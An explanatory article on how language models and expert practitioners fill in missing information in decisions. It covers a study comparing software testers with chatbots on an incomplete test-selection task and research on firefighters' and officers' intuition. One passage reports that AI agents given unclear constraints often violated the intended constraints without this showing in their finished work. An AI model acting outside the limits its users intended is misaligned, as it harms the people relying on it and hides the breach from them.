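# How language models and human practitioners fill in missing information when they make decisions

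## Decisions that depend on information nobody has stated

An underspecified decision problem is a request for a choice that leaves out a fact, goal or consequence on which the right choice depends. "Should we release the software on Friday?" is underspecified unless the person asking also says how bad the known faults are and what harm a week's delay would do. Practitioners, meaning people who make a given kind of decision at work (testers, lawyers, doctors, managers), constantly meet these gaps in information and fill them from experience. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now receive the same requests and fill the gaps from their training. Both fill a gap with a default assumption, which is something the person or model treats as true without being told, usually because it is the typical case.

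People leave out information even when they are trying not to. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes an experiment in which hired annotators had to pass on a complete instruction through a chat window. They conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues studied what people leave out. Three junior researchers spent two weeks using an AI research agent, a model that searches the web and writes a report, and reworded many of their queries after seeing an answer. Of 203 reworded queries, 176 had at first lacked something that the final wording contained. Among those 176, 45% had lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a place, 37% the proper technical term, and 33% a preference, such as the criteria for a comparison. Because Wen and colleagues selected queries that the researchers had gone back to fix, these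 figures are weak evidence of how often people omit information.

### Why one question can get two answers

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers set its billions of internal numbers by training it on an enormous amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions. To write an answer, the software repeatedly applies the function, picks a token and adds it to the text.

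*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that the software picks each token by a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls the weights. Two runs, meaning separate attempts at the same prompt with no memory of each other, can therefore differ at a single token and end in different choices. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) notes that repeated calls can differ even at a temperature of zero, which should force the most likely token every time. One cause, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), is that providers process many users' requests together, and the results of the arithmetic can vary slightly depending on which requests share the batch. Providers may also release a new version of a model under the old name.

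The small numerical differences matter most when several tokens have similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that they hardly changed token probabilities near 0 or 1 but had a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Users of commercial models cannot turn off sampling, the larger source of chance, either, because providers run the models at a hidden temperature, as *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) points out. A chatbot's answer is therefore one random draw, and measuring the model's run-to-run consistency (how often separate runs give the same choice) requires repeated runs.

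### Gaps, ambiguous words and an unknown future

Missing information is different from ambiguity. Hopkins, Boggust and Suresh illustrate this with two questions in *Chatbot Evaluation Is (Sometimes) Ill-Posed*. "What is a bank?" could be about rivers or money, while "x + y = 36, solve for z" has only one reading but nobody can answer it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that an ambiguous request leaves it unclear which problem the user means, while an underspecified one poses a clear problem but omits information needed to solve it. They add that ambiguity tends to be visible because the request contains the competing readings, whereas nothing in the request shows that information is missing.

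*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from workplace tasks for AI agents (models that carry out a task step by step with software tools) and compared methods of removal using Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Vague phrases such as "the file" often led the agent to make confident wrong assumptions, while deleting the information entirely could give it a better chance of noticing that something was missing.

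In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote versions of 48 computer tasks with ambiguous or missing information and tested five models on them: two versions of DeepSeek V4, two of GPT-5.6, and GLM-5.3. Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, whether it concerned the goal, the context or the constraints on what the agent may do. Most worryingly, when constraints were unclear or absent, the completion rate was only 2.1 percentage points lower than with a full brief, but the share of runs that respected the intended constraints fell by 73 points. The finished work may not show that the agent broke a rule it was never told about.

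A gap also differs from ordinary uncertainty about the future. Even with a complete file, nobody can be sure whether a given student will drop out of college. Researchers usually divide uncertainty into lack of knowledge, which more data would reduce, and randomness in the world, which it would not. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that underspecification, where a request leaves out information needed to answer it, fits neither category. They give the example of someone asking when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. Even if a model's training data included every release date, it would not show which country the user meant. More training therefore cannot solve the problem, but asking the user can. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the concept of underspecification to agents that must decide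 when to ask for clarification.

### How costs turn a risk into a choice

A decision involves a set of options, evidence about what is likely, and the consequences of choosing wrongly. The consequences matter as much as the evidence, though people tend to focus on the evidence.

Suppose there are two options, to act or to hold, and acting is right only if some event is going to happen. Call the probability of the event $p$. Acting turns out wrong with probability $1-p$, and that mistake, a false positive, costs $c_{FP}$. Holding turns out wrong with probability $p$, and that mistake, a false negative, costs $c_{FN}$. On average, then, acting costs $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ and holding costs $p\,c_{FN}$. The two are equal when $c_{FP} = p\,(c_{FP}+c_{FN})$, which gives a threshold:

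$$p^* = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

Above $p^*$ acting is cheaper, and below it holding is.

Yamin and colleagues, who use this rule to train small models, apply it to a 27-year-old student who has no scholarship and has passed none of nine courses over two semesters. The college can offer academic support or hold back. Support that the student did not need costs 100; failing to step in before a dropout costs 1,000. The threshold is 100/1,100, or 0.091, so the college should step in even if it thinks the student will very probably stay. Take a risk of 30%, a figure chosen here for easy arithmetic. Stepping in costs 0.7 × 100 = 70 on average and holding costs 0.3 × 1,000 = 300. Now swap the two costs and leave the student exactly as before:

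| Cost of unneeded support | Cost of a missed dropout | Threshold | Average cost of support at 30% risk | Average cost of holding at 30% risk | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.091 | 70 | 300 | Support |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.909 | 700 | 30 | Hold |
| Not stated | 1,000 | None | Unknown | 300 | Depends on the missing cost |

Pauker and Kassirer brought this rule into medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* The medical version replaces the harm of a missed case with the benefit of treating a sick patient, and the harm of a false positive with the harm of needless treatment. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) write the threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), so a treatment with nine times as much benefit as harm is worth giving when the chance of disease is above 10%.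 They put treatment cases to 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, and found that fewer chose to treat as the threshold rose. Few clinicians calculate the threshold at the bedside, but *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* observes that they may treat malaria when it is not very probable, yet want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

The bottom row of the table is the underspecified case. Yamin and colleagues replace the cost of unneeded support with a statement of similar length that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The student's file is as informative as before, but without that cost it doesn't determine a choice. They score a response as correct if it gives the probability, names the missing cost and makes no decision.

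Anyone who decides without being told the cost of unneeded support has assumed one, whether they know it or not. With a 30% risk of dropout and a cost of 1,000 for a missed dropout, offering support has the lower expected cost only if unneeded support costs less than 300/0.7, or about 429. Someone who offers support is therefore assuming a cost below 429, and someone who holds is assuming a higher one.

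The strict scoring is open to an objection here. Yamin and colleagues chose the 45 minutes as an irrelevant detail, and nobody can convert minutes into their costs, which have no units. But someone who has run a student support office may well read the sentence as showing that support takes little of a tutor's time, and 45 minutes hardly seems nearly half as serious as losing a student. That person would offer support and would quite likely be right. They could also be wrong, for example if the office has ten places and forty students who need one. A colleague who saw only the decision could not tell which assumption had produced it.

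### Which gaps matter

Missing information does not always affect a decision. Suppose the college knows only that unneeded support costs between 50 and 200. Every figure in that range is below 429, so the college would make the same choice whichever figure was correct. A decision is determinable when it would be the same whatever the missing information turned out to be. By the definition at the start, a problem with a determinable decision is not underspecified, however much the request leaves out.

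Huang, Zhang and colleagues build their formal definition on this idea. An answer counts as known if every state of affairs that fits what the user has said leads to it. Otherwise, the problem is underspecified. Their example is a guessing game about animals. A player who knows only that the animal can swim may still have to choose between a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. To be sure of identifying it, the player needs to know whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers, although a "yes" to gills is enough to identify the shark. So an answer can depend on several missing facts together, and which of them matter can depend on the answers so far.

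Decision theory also measures the value of a missing piece of information, as the expected result of deciding with it minus the expected result of deciding without it. Suppose unneeded support costs either 100 or 1,000, with even odds. Without knowing which, the college does best to hold, at an average cost of 300. If it can find out first, it offers support when the figure is 100 (an average cost of 70) and holds when it is 1,000 (300), for an overall average of 185. Finding out is therefore worth 115, and the college should ask if the time and trouble of asking amount to less than that. If the two possible figures were 100 and 200, the college would offer support either way, so finding out would be worth nothing. *Uncertainty and Denial* states the general rule that one should be indifferent to information if and only if it cannot affect the decision, and adds that people often want information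 that cannot affect it anyway.

Pu and colleagues test whether a gap matters by removing a detail and letting agents attempt the task several times. They call the gap outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if results vary, and benign if the agents reliably succeed. This test is practical, but it doesn't quite measure whether a case is determinable, meaning that every assumption would lead to the same choice. A gap can also be benign because the agents' default assumption happened to be correct. An agent that guesses the typical case will succeed in many tests, so the gaps look benign, but it will fail when a user's situation is atypical.

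### Four ways to respond

When missing information matters to a decision, a person or a model can respond in four ways. They can ask a clarifying question ("How bad is it to give a student support they don't need?"). They can answer on a stated assumption ("If losing a student is much worse than giving unneeded support, offer support"), which the reader can then correct. They can answer on an unstated assumption ("Offer support"), which the reader cannot see. Or they can abstain, declining to decide because information is missing and ideally saying what is missing, as in the scoring of the dropout case.

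Real answers combine these approaches. A very long reply that covers every possibility, for example, states many assumptions and leaves the user to choose among them. Kirchhof and colleagues count such a reply as a failure, along with asking so many questions that the user gives up. Pu and colleagues list other drawbacks of asking questions: the interruption, the delay while work stops, and the loss of trust when an agent asks too much.

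Wen and colleagues gave shortened queries to three research agents (DR Tulu-8B, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools), none of them among the strongest models of December 2026. Each agent most often answered without indicating that anything was missing. When an agent did acknowledge a gap, it usually stated an assumption and continued without asking.

In three of the four conditions, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers without them. This doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm, because the agents may have done so mainly when the gap in information was serious, as Wen and colleagues suggest. Mild gaps are easier to fill by guessing.

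### Missing facts and missing preferences

Some gaps have a true answer that somebody knows or could look up, such as the release date in a given country or whether the student has already taken a full-time job. Others have no answer until a particular person supplies one. Hopkins and colleagues describe two users who ask a chatbot for a picture of America's founding fathers. One is revising for a history test and wants accuracy, while the other wants ideas for a creative retelling, so no picture is right for both, even though no word in the request is ambiguous.

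The harms and expenses of a decision often depend on both facts and preferences. How many staff hours an intervention takes is a fact. How much a college minds losing a student, compared with spending money on one who would have stayed, is a preference, and two well-run colleges can differ on it. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* raises the harder question of how anyone would quantify the psychological and social harms of a preventive double mastectomy for a woman whose BRCA1 mutation greatly raises her risk of breast cancer. Two patients who are told they have the same risk can choose differently without either making a mistake.

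The best response depends on what kind of information is missing. An agent can often find a missing fact by searching, but not a preference that the user has never expressed. Wen and colleagues argue that agents should learn to distinguish what more searching can settle from what only the user can supply. But asking the user doesn't always help. Kirchhof and colleagues note that users can mostly clarify what they want done but may not know a missing fact any better than the model does. Huang, Zhang and colleagues concede that no available evidence can fill some gaps. In those cases, the agent can either abstain or decide on an assumption and say so.

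Whether the missing information is a fact or a preference also affects what researchers can learn by comparing models with practitioners. If it is a fact, they can check both guesses against the truth, and the model's may be more accurate. Guesses about a preference can only be checked against what the person whose decision it is would have wanted. A model that agrees with nine out of ten experienced managers has matched a common preference, but that is of little use to someone who works for the manager who disagrees.

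## Software testers and chatbots given the same incomplete problem

Software testers often have to decide which checks to run before a deadline without knowing where the faults are. In *Unveiling Assumptions*, Gomes de Oliveira Neto (2024) gave 127 testers and four chatbots a small, underspecified decision problem based on this situation. The study is an early direct comparison of practitioners and models.

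### Natalie's choice

Respondents imagine that they are Natalie, a tester on her first day at a company, who knows little about the game she has to test. She has three manual test cases, which are lists of steps for a tester to carry out by hand:

| Test | Steps |
|---|---|
| New hero | Select "New game", create a new hero, save the hero, start the game |
| Random hero | Select "New game", generate a random hero, save the hero, start the game |
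| Load game | Select "Load game", select a previous game file, load the game |

The weekend is close and Natalie only has time for two of them. Respondents choose a pair and explain why, but there is no correct answer. Gomes de Oliveira Neto left out the facts that would settle the choice, such as the goal of the testing, which requirements matter most and how people usually play the game. The aim was to make testers use their gut feeling, a quick judgement from experience.

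Natalie has to skip one of the three tests. The two hero tests share three of their four steps, so running either one will check the menu, saving a hero and starting the game. Skipping the other would leave only one step untested, but skipping the load game test would mean nobody checks loading at all. That is a good reason to run the load game test, unless loading is very unlikely to fail or players hardly use it.

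Which hero test Natalie should skip depends on how likely each way of making a hero is to be faulty and how much harm a fault would do. The task gives neither, so the figures here are invented. Suppose creating a hero has a 5% chance of a fault with a harm of 10, and generating a random one has a 10% chance of a fault with a harm of 4. If a test always finds the fault, skipping the new hero test adds 0.5 harm on average and skipping the random hero test adds 0.4, so she should skip the random hero test. If a random hero fault had a harm of 6 instead, skipping its test would add 0.6, so she should skip the new hero test.

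It also doesn't specify whether a saved game exists. If there isn't one and Natalie can't make one, she can't run the load game test, which leaves only the two hero tests.

### What the testers chose

Gomes de Oliveira Neto collected the testers' answers with an anonymous polling tool during live presentations at two European companies. Of the 135 people who responded, 127 agreed to take part in the study: 110 at one company in June 2019 and 17 at the other in April 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so none of the participants could have used it.

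The most popular pair was new hero with load game, which 53.5% of people chose. Another 42.6% chose random hero with load game, and only five people (3.9%) chose the two hero tests. The pattern was similar at every level of experience.

Gomes de Oliveira Neto interprets this as a preference for diversity, because 96% of testers picked two dissimilar tests and earlier research found that varied sets of tests tend to be more cost-effective. But both popular pairs contain load game, so a tester who thought loading was important would have made the same choices as one who valued variety. The choice also doesn't seem to take years of practice, because anyone who reads the steps can see that the hero tests overlap.

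Testers who preferred the random hero test often said they chose it because randomness could expose bugs, or because it covered about as much as the new hero test, with the randomness as a bonus.

### What the chatbots chose

The chatbots were OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.0 and ChatGPT 3.5, Google's Bard (since renamed Gemini) and Microsoft's Copilot. Gomes de Oliveira Neto gave the problem five times to each of the first three and five times to each of Copilot's three modes (More Creative, More Balanced and More Precise), starting a new session every time, for a total of 30 runs. The testers' and chatbots' answers are public in the *Package for the paper Unveiling Assumptions*, dated 6 February 2024. The chatbots are therefore almost three years older than the strongest models of December 2026.

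| Respondent | New hero and load game | Random hero and load game | New hero and random hero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 testers | 53.5% | 42.6% | 3.9% |
| ChatGPT 4.0, 5 runs | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot, 15 runs | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, 5 runs | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Bard, 5 runs | 0 | 0 | 5 |

ChatGPT 4.0 justified its pair by saying that the tests covered two different areas of the game that players were likely to use often. It called random hero redundant because new hero already covered the core function. Copilot argued similarly but in less detail, saying that new hero checks the basics and that loading is crucial for players who want to continue. It called random hero "interesting" but said it had no direct impact on the core gameplay. Unlike the other chatbots, Copilot did not explicitly mention diversity, risk or saving time.

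ChatGPT 3.5 usually argued that starting a new game is fundamental and common, while loading is secondary and perhaps less likely to have faults that stop people playing. It also claimed diversity for the two hero tests, on the grounds that one of them involves randomness. In the one run where it chose new hero and load game, its main argument was diversity again. Any two of the three tests differ in some respect, so "diversity" can support any pair until somebody says which differences matter. A user who saw just one of these answers would have had no hint that the same argument could lead to the opposite choice. (Whether such reasons explain a model's choice at all is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

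Bard recommended the two hero tests because they covered variations of starting a game, would help Natalie get to know the game, and didn't require a saved file. The last reason is a good one, since the task doesn't specify whether a saved file exists. Bard's reason for rejecting random hero with load game was much weaker. It described both tests as focused on hero creation, but load game doesn't create a hero. Bard's rejection of this pair, which 42.6% of testers chose, was therefore based at least partly on its misreading of the task.

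Bard added that another option might be better depending on the context. This acknowledges that information is missing but doesn't specify what, so Natalie wouldn't know what to ask her new colleagues.

### What each side assumed

Neither the testers nor the chatbots knew anything about the game's players, yet both relied on assumptions about what players do most. Both also considered the value of dissimilar tests and the idea that a newcomer should use testing to learn the system. Gomes de Oliveira Neto points out that none of these factors appeared in the task.

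Only the testers treated the random hero as a risk. The chatbots noticed the randomness, but ChatGPT 3.5 used it as evidence of variety and Copilot set it aside as a side feature. The chatbots that dropped random hero assumed that its failure would do little harm because players can do without it, while the testers who kept it made an assumption about how likely it was to have a fault. A complete argument needs to consider both the harm and the probability.

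The testers' assumption is plausible because a generator can combine attributes in ways its programmers never tried. But it is weaker than it looks, because Natalie will run the test once and see only one hero. If one in fifty generated heroes is broken, she will miss the fault 98% of the time.

Gomes de Oliveira Neto summarises the reasons without counting how many testers or runs they came from, so it is also hard to tell how common each assumption was.

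### Thirty runs or four chatbots?

The most striking result is that no run chose random hero with load game (the column of zeros in the table), whereas more than two in five testers did.

Suppose that every run were an independent draw from the testers' distribution of choices. Each would then have a probability of 1 − 0.426 = 0.574 of avoiding the pair, and the probability that all 30 avoid it would be

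$$0.574^{30} \approx 0.00000006,$$

or about 6 in 100 million. That looks like overwhelming evidence that chatbots lack an intuition many testers have. But if each chatbot counts as one respondent, the probability is $0.574^4$, or about 11%. Four testers picked at random would avoid the pair about one time in nine.

Counting chatbots rather than answers is the safer choice. A tester who likes "new hero" with "load game" would probably say so nearly every time if we asked her Natalie's question 30 times and erased her memory after each answer. The same calculation would then give odds of 6 in 100 million that she chooses like a tester, although she is one. Her repeated answers would show that she is consistent but tell us almost nothing about other testers.

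Treating repeated responses as though they came from independent participants is a mistake that Lin (2025) calls pseudoreplication in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*. Lin argues that when several models are compared, the independent unit is the model. With fewer than five models, researchers should treat the results as describing only those models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) distinguishes two senses of independence. Fresh runs may well be independent draws from one model's distribution of answers, but they aren't independent in the way that answers from different people are.

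So the runs are good evidence about the chatbot that produced them. If Copilot chose random hero with load game as often as the testers did, it would go 15 runs without that pair only about 0.02% of the time, so Copilot almost certainly differs from the testers on this prompt. Five runs are much weaker evidence, because a chatbot that chose the pair at the testers' rate would still avoid it in all five about 6% of the time.

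Even four respondents may be too many. OpenAI made both versions of ChatGPT, and Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models. The answer changes enormously with what one counts:

| What counts as one respondent | Number | Probability that all avoid the pair |
|---|---|---|
| A run | 30 | 0.000006% |
| A chatbot, with Copilot's modes separate | 6 | 3.6% |
| A chatbot | 4 | 11% |
| A developer of the underlying models | 2 | 33% |

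Models from different developers also tend to make similar errors. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked sixteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, to estimate how the public had answered 961 survey questions. They defined a model as worth $r$ respondents if its average squared error equalled that of a random sample of $r$ people. The best model was worth 23 respondents. All sixteen combined were worth 25, but would have been worth 207 if their errors had been unrelated.

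This is because the models mostly made the same errors. Bang and colleagues show that averaging two equally accurate models whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$ is $2/(1+\rho)$ times as useful as using one. The average is twice as useful if the errors are uncorrelated, but only 11% more useful at $\rho = 0.8$. Pairs of GPT and Claude models of similar strength had correlations between 0.68 and 0.81.

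Models that share so many errors about what people think probably don't fill gaps in a testing problem independently, although estimating public opinion is a different task from choosing tests, and nobody seems to have measured how much the chatbots in Natalie's case overlap. Generating more simulated answers doesn't correct shared errors. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) warns that a large number of them can give an estimate that looks precise but is systematically biased.

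Counting chatbots still leaves at least one difference from the testers. ChatGPT 3.5 and Bard mostly chose the two hero tests, a choice only 3.9% of testers made. The probability that at least two of four randomly chosen testers would make it is about 0.9%. The popularity of a rare choice among the chatbots is therefore better evidence of a difference than the absence of a common one, though the absence is more noticeable. However, both calculations test patterns that stood out only after the answers were in, so low probabilities are weaker evidence than they seem.

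### The order of the options

The pairs appeared in the same order for every tester and chatbot: the two hero tests, then new hero with load game, then random hero with load game. Compared with the testers, the chatbots chose the first option more often and never chose the last. A bias towards options near the top of a list would produce both differences, even if the chatbots assumed nothing about games.

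Some models do have such a bias. On questions with four options, *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT models, Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to choose the first option most, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose the last. With five options, ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo favoured the fourth or fifth. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided option D, the last of four, but its test could not show whether the cause was the position or the letter. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) separated position from label by numbering the options backwards, and the models still favoured the options that came early. That bias grew with the number of options, so it may be weaker with Natalie's three.

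Models don't always favour the first option. In *PerSo* (2026), which randomised the order of two options in a persuasion task, 12 of 15 models chose the first between 45% and 58% of the time. The other three, Gemma-27B and two versions of DeepSeek, preferred the second. Order also can't explain every result in Natalie's case, because ChatGPT 4.0 and Copilot chose the middle option in all 20 of their runs.

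Gomes de Oliveira Neto kept the order fixed so that the chatbots would get the same problem as the testers. That is reasonable for a comparison with people, but it means the effect of the order can't be separated from the effect of the content. According to *GYROval* (2026), telling a model that the order is random doesn't remove the bias, and reordering the options is the only workable remedy for models that users reach through a developer's servers. Three pairs have six possible orders, so running each order five times would take 30 runs per chatbot.

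### Follow-ups and the missing rerun

One simple task can't show how testers and chatbots differ in general, and Gomes de Oliveira Neto describes the findings as preliminary. He kept the problem simple to avoid overloading a live audience. Most of the testers (110 of 127) worked at one company. Because no choice is correct, the results can't show whether the testers or the chatbots had better judgement.

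He planned to repeat the study with more models, variations of the task and an exchange between testers and chatbots. As of December 2026, no rerun on models from 2025 or 2026 seems to have been published. The closest follow-up is a master's thesis he supervised, *Evaluating the Impact of a Multi-Agent AI Assistant on Human Creativity* (Cai, 2026), which tried out a chatbot called WICKED. One of its two agents, the Assumption Buster, challenges the tester's assumptions, which is quite different from recommending a pair of tests.

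Ten participants wrote tests with and without the chatbot WICKED. It didn't increase the number of tests, and its effect on their novelty was inconclusive. Test quality improved only on the more complex of two systems, where the chatbot brought up faults that testers working without it had missed, including one in how the software handled simultaneous operations. Participants also found it slow. With only ten participants, the result is tentative, but it makes sense that challenging testers' assumptions would help most on complex systems, where there are more opportunities to miss a wrong one.

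A chatbot that makes its own recommendation could make people more confident than they should be. In *Influence of LLM Prioritizations on Human Decisions in Requirements Engineering* (Pir Muhammad, Berntsson Svensson and Inayat, 2026), people ranked the requirements of two hypothetical software projects and then saw a model's ranking. Most kept their original decisions but became more confident in them, though going over a decision twice might raise confidence by itself. A tester in Natalie's position could likewise become surer of her pair after reading ChatGPT's answer without learning anything more about where the bugs were.

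Anyone who reruns Natalie's problem on current models will need to change it, because the task and the testers' percentages have been public since 2024 and newer models may have been trained on them. Bang and colleagues suspected this kind of memorisation when Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, compared with 13 to 79 on the six other survey programmes. If a model chose random hero with load game today, the choice might reflect a suspicion of randomness like the testers', or it might come from the paper being in its training data. Giving new tasks to new testers and to models in the same month would avoid this problem.

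## How practitioners decide by gut feeling

Gomes de Oliveira Neto wanted the testers to go by gut feeling, which psychologists who study expertise explain in fairly ordinary terms. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, defined intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation gives an expert access to information in memory that provides the answer. Much of the early evidence came from chess. By one estimate, masters learn 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, so a good move can occur to them before they have calculated anything.

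In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both endorse Simon's definition of intuition, although Kahneman's experiments had mostly shown intuition going wrong and Klein had studied professionals whose intuition worked.

### The first option that works

Klein's early evidence came from firefighting. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years of experience, about difficult incidents. Each officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then went back over it on a timeline, asking what the officer had noticed at each point, what else he could have done and why he chose as he did. The 32 incidents contained 156 decision points, moments when at least two courses of action were open.

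The officers deliberately compared options at only 18 of the 156 decision points, although the researchers had expected them to compare a couple. At 127 points (81%), an officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and responded in the usual way. Officers made 132 of the decisions in less than a minute. According to an account published by the USDA Forest Service, the experts told the researchers that they never made decisions and simply followed procedures.

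Klein called this process recognition-primed decision making. It starts when a cue, such as the colour of the smoke, reminds the commander of a type of situation. *Command decisions* (Tissington, 2004) lists four things that come with the recognition: expectations about what will happen, plausible goals, the cues worth watching and typical actions. The commander then imagines carrying out the first action that comes to mind. If it would work here, the commander orders it. If it has a flaw, the commander changes it, or imagines the next most plausible action if there is no easy fix. The commander stops searching at the first action that will do, even if a better one exists.

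A fire at a chemical plant shows how practitioners can fill in a missing fact by recognition. Firefighters usually use foam on burning chemicals because it smothers them. But nearby storage tanks were heating up and could have exploded, and water cools better than foam. Using both at once would have diluted the foam, so the commander started with water. He had no temperature reading, but he recognized from the steam and heat waves coming off the tanks when they had cooled enough, and then switched to foam.

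In another incident, an officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was getting very hot but was strangely quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed within a minute, because the real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues suggest he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the weak effect of the water did not fit together as they normally would. He never worked out what he was missing, but leaving was the right choice under almost any explanation he might have thought of, so the decision was close to determinable in the sense used earlier.

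One fire, at an oil pumping station, took almost a week to contain, and Klein and colleagues did not consider the local firefighters experts in anything like it. They recognised far fewer of the situations there:

| How officers reached a decision | Pumping station | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar situation | 10 (45%) | 117 (87%) |
| Compared options | 8 (36%) | 10 (7%) |
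| Worked out a new option | 4 (18%) | 7 (5%) |

Unfamiliarity is probably part of the reason, but the officers at the pumping station also had more time and usually made decisions as a group.

The 81% figure describes how officers decided, not how often they were right, which Klein and colleagues did not set out to measure. It also relies on the officers' memories, and 11 of the 32 incidents had happened more than three years earlier. People also have limited insight into their own reasons, as a later section discusses. As a sensible precaution, the interviewers first asked questions designed to bring out deliberate comparison, and looked for another explanation only when they found none. But they sometimes had to suggest the alternative options themselves, so some of the 156 points may never have felt like decisions to the officers.

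Nobody handed the commander a list of options at any of the 156 points, whereas Natalie's problem gives testers three pairs of tests to choose from. In *It's About Time*, a study of software professionals, Fagerholm, De los Ríos and colleagues (2022) point out that people often commit to an action without comparing several. A tester at work might start with the test that seems most worrying and see how far she gets by Friday evening. The poll may therefore have captured less of the testers' gut feeling than Gomes de Oliveira Neto hoped.

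### How a frame fills gaps

Recognition explains why experts are fast but only partly explains where the missing facts come from. Data-frame theory explains more. A frame is a story, map or other mental structure that someone uses to interpret data. In *FOCUS*, Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) developed the theory for the US Army. In *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006) suggested that it might be useful for intelligent computer systems.

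The first one or two facts that a person notices suggest a frame. The frame then guides what the person looks for next, which facts seem relevant and what they appear to mean. It also has slots, which the person can fill by inference when information is missing. For example, an officer who sees a house on fire may assume a standard layout of rooms, because his idea of a typical house fire includes one. He may not notice that he has made this default assumption.

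When a fact doesn't fit the frame, the person can question the frame, compare it with another or replace it. They can also keep the frame and explain the fact away, which is reasonable if the fact is wrong but dangerous if the frame is wrong. Lost drivers do this when they decide that a road missing from the map must be new, which Sieck and colleagues call "bending the map".

Experience seems to help people question a frame. Sieck and colleagues gave a real case from Kosovo to laypeople, trained novices and people with field experience in information operations (military work that includes influencing what a population thinks). American troops had been escorting Serb students' buses to college because a bomb had killed 17 people on a bus two years earlier. The troops gradually replaced the armoured escort with a lightly armed guard and aerial surveillance, and daily ridership fell from 60–80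 to 10.

The students stopped riding because their mothers would not let them, although it is natural to assume that the students made the decision themselves. Among participants with field experience, 23% asked whether someone else was making the decision, compared with 9% of novices and 5% of laypeople. Half of those the researchers classed as experts asked this. Only three participants in the whole study suggested that the families were responsible, and field experience made no difference to whether participants suggested it.

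The groups were small, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Still, the experienced participants were better at noticing that they had assumed something than at guessing what was true, though most of those with field experience didn't question the assumption either.

### Assumptions people know they are making

Lipshitz and Strauss (1997), in *Coping with Uncertainty*, studied gaps that people had noticed. They asked 102 students at an Israeli military staff college, most of them officers, to describe a decision they had made under uncertainty, before the course could influence their answers. Lipshitz and Strauss defined uncertainty as a sense of doubt that blocks or delays action, and found 122 instances of it. They sorted these by the source of the doubt and by what the officer did about it:

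| Response | Lacked information | Did not understand the situation | Torn between options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced the uncertainty, for example by gathering information or asking for advice | 7 | 20 | 3 |
| Reasoned from an assumption | 12 | 13 | 2 |
| Forestalled a bad outcome, for example by preparing a response to it | 8 | 13 | 7 |
| Weighed pros and cons | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| Suppressed the doubt, for example by ignoring it or taking a gamble | 5 | 4 | 5 |
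| Total | 36 | 54 | 32 |

Practitioners who use assumption-based reasoning fill gaps in what they know with beliefs that fit the known facts, and give up those beliefs if new evidence contradicts them. Someone who ignores the uncertainty may act on the same beliefs, but has no plan to give them up.

When officers lacked information, they most often reasoned from an assumption (33%). This pattern is less distinctive than Lipshitz and Strauss suggest, because they print 4% for officers who did not understand the situation, while their own counts (13 of 54) give 24%. The difference is clear only for officers torn between options, 6% of whom relied on an assumption.

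Lipshitz and Strauss propose that people first try to understand the situation. If they can't make sense of it, they look for more information. If no more is available, they make an assumption or prepare for things to go wrong. If several options look good enough, they weigh the pros and cons, and they suppress their doubts as a last resort. This sequence is a hypothesis, because the officers' stories were not clear enough about the order of events to test it. None of the officers put a number on the uncertainty, so they didn't calculate anything like the threshold for supporting a student.

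People can, however, take the consequences of a mistake into account without calculating them. Lipshitz and Strauss describe an earlier study of fighter pilots whose sensors gave incomplete information about a threat. If the sensors confirmed a threat but could not identify it, pilots assumed the worst, reasoning that an unidentifiable system was probably new and therefore more dangerous. If the sensors could not confirm a threat, pilots tended to assume there wasn't one until they knew more, because evading it would almost certainly expose them to other threats they knew about. The pilots' default assumptions therefore depended partly on the consequences of being wrong.

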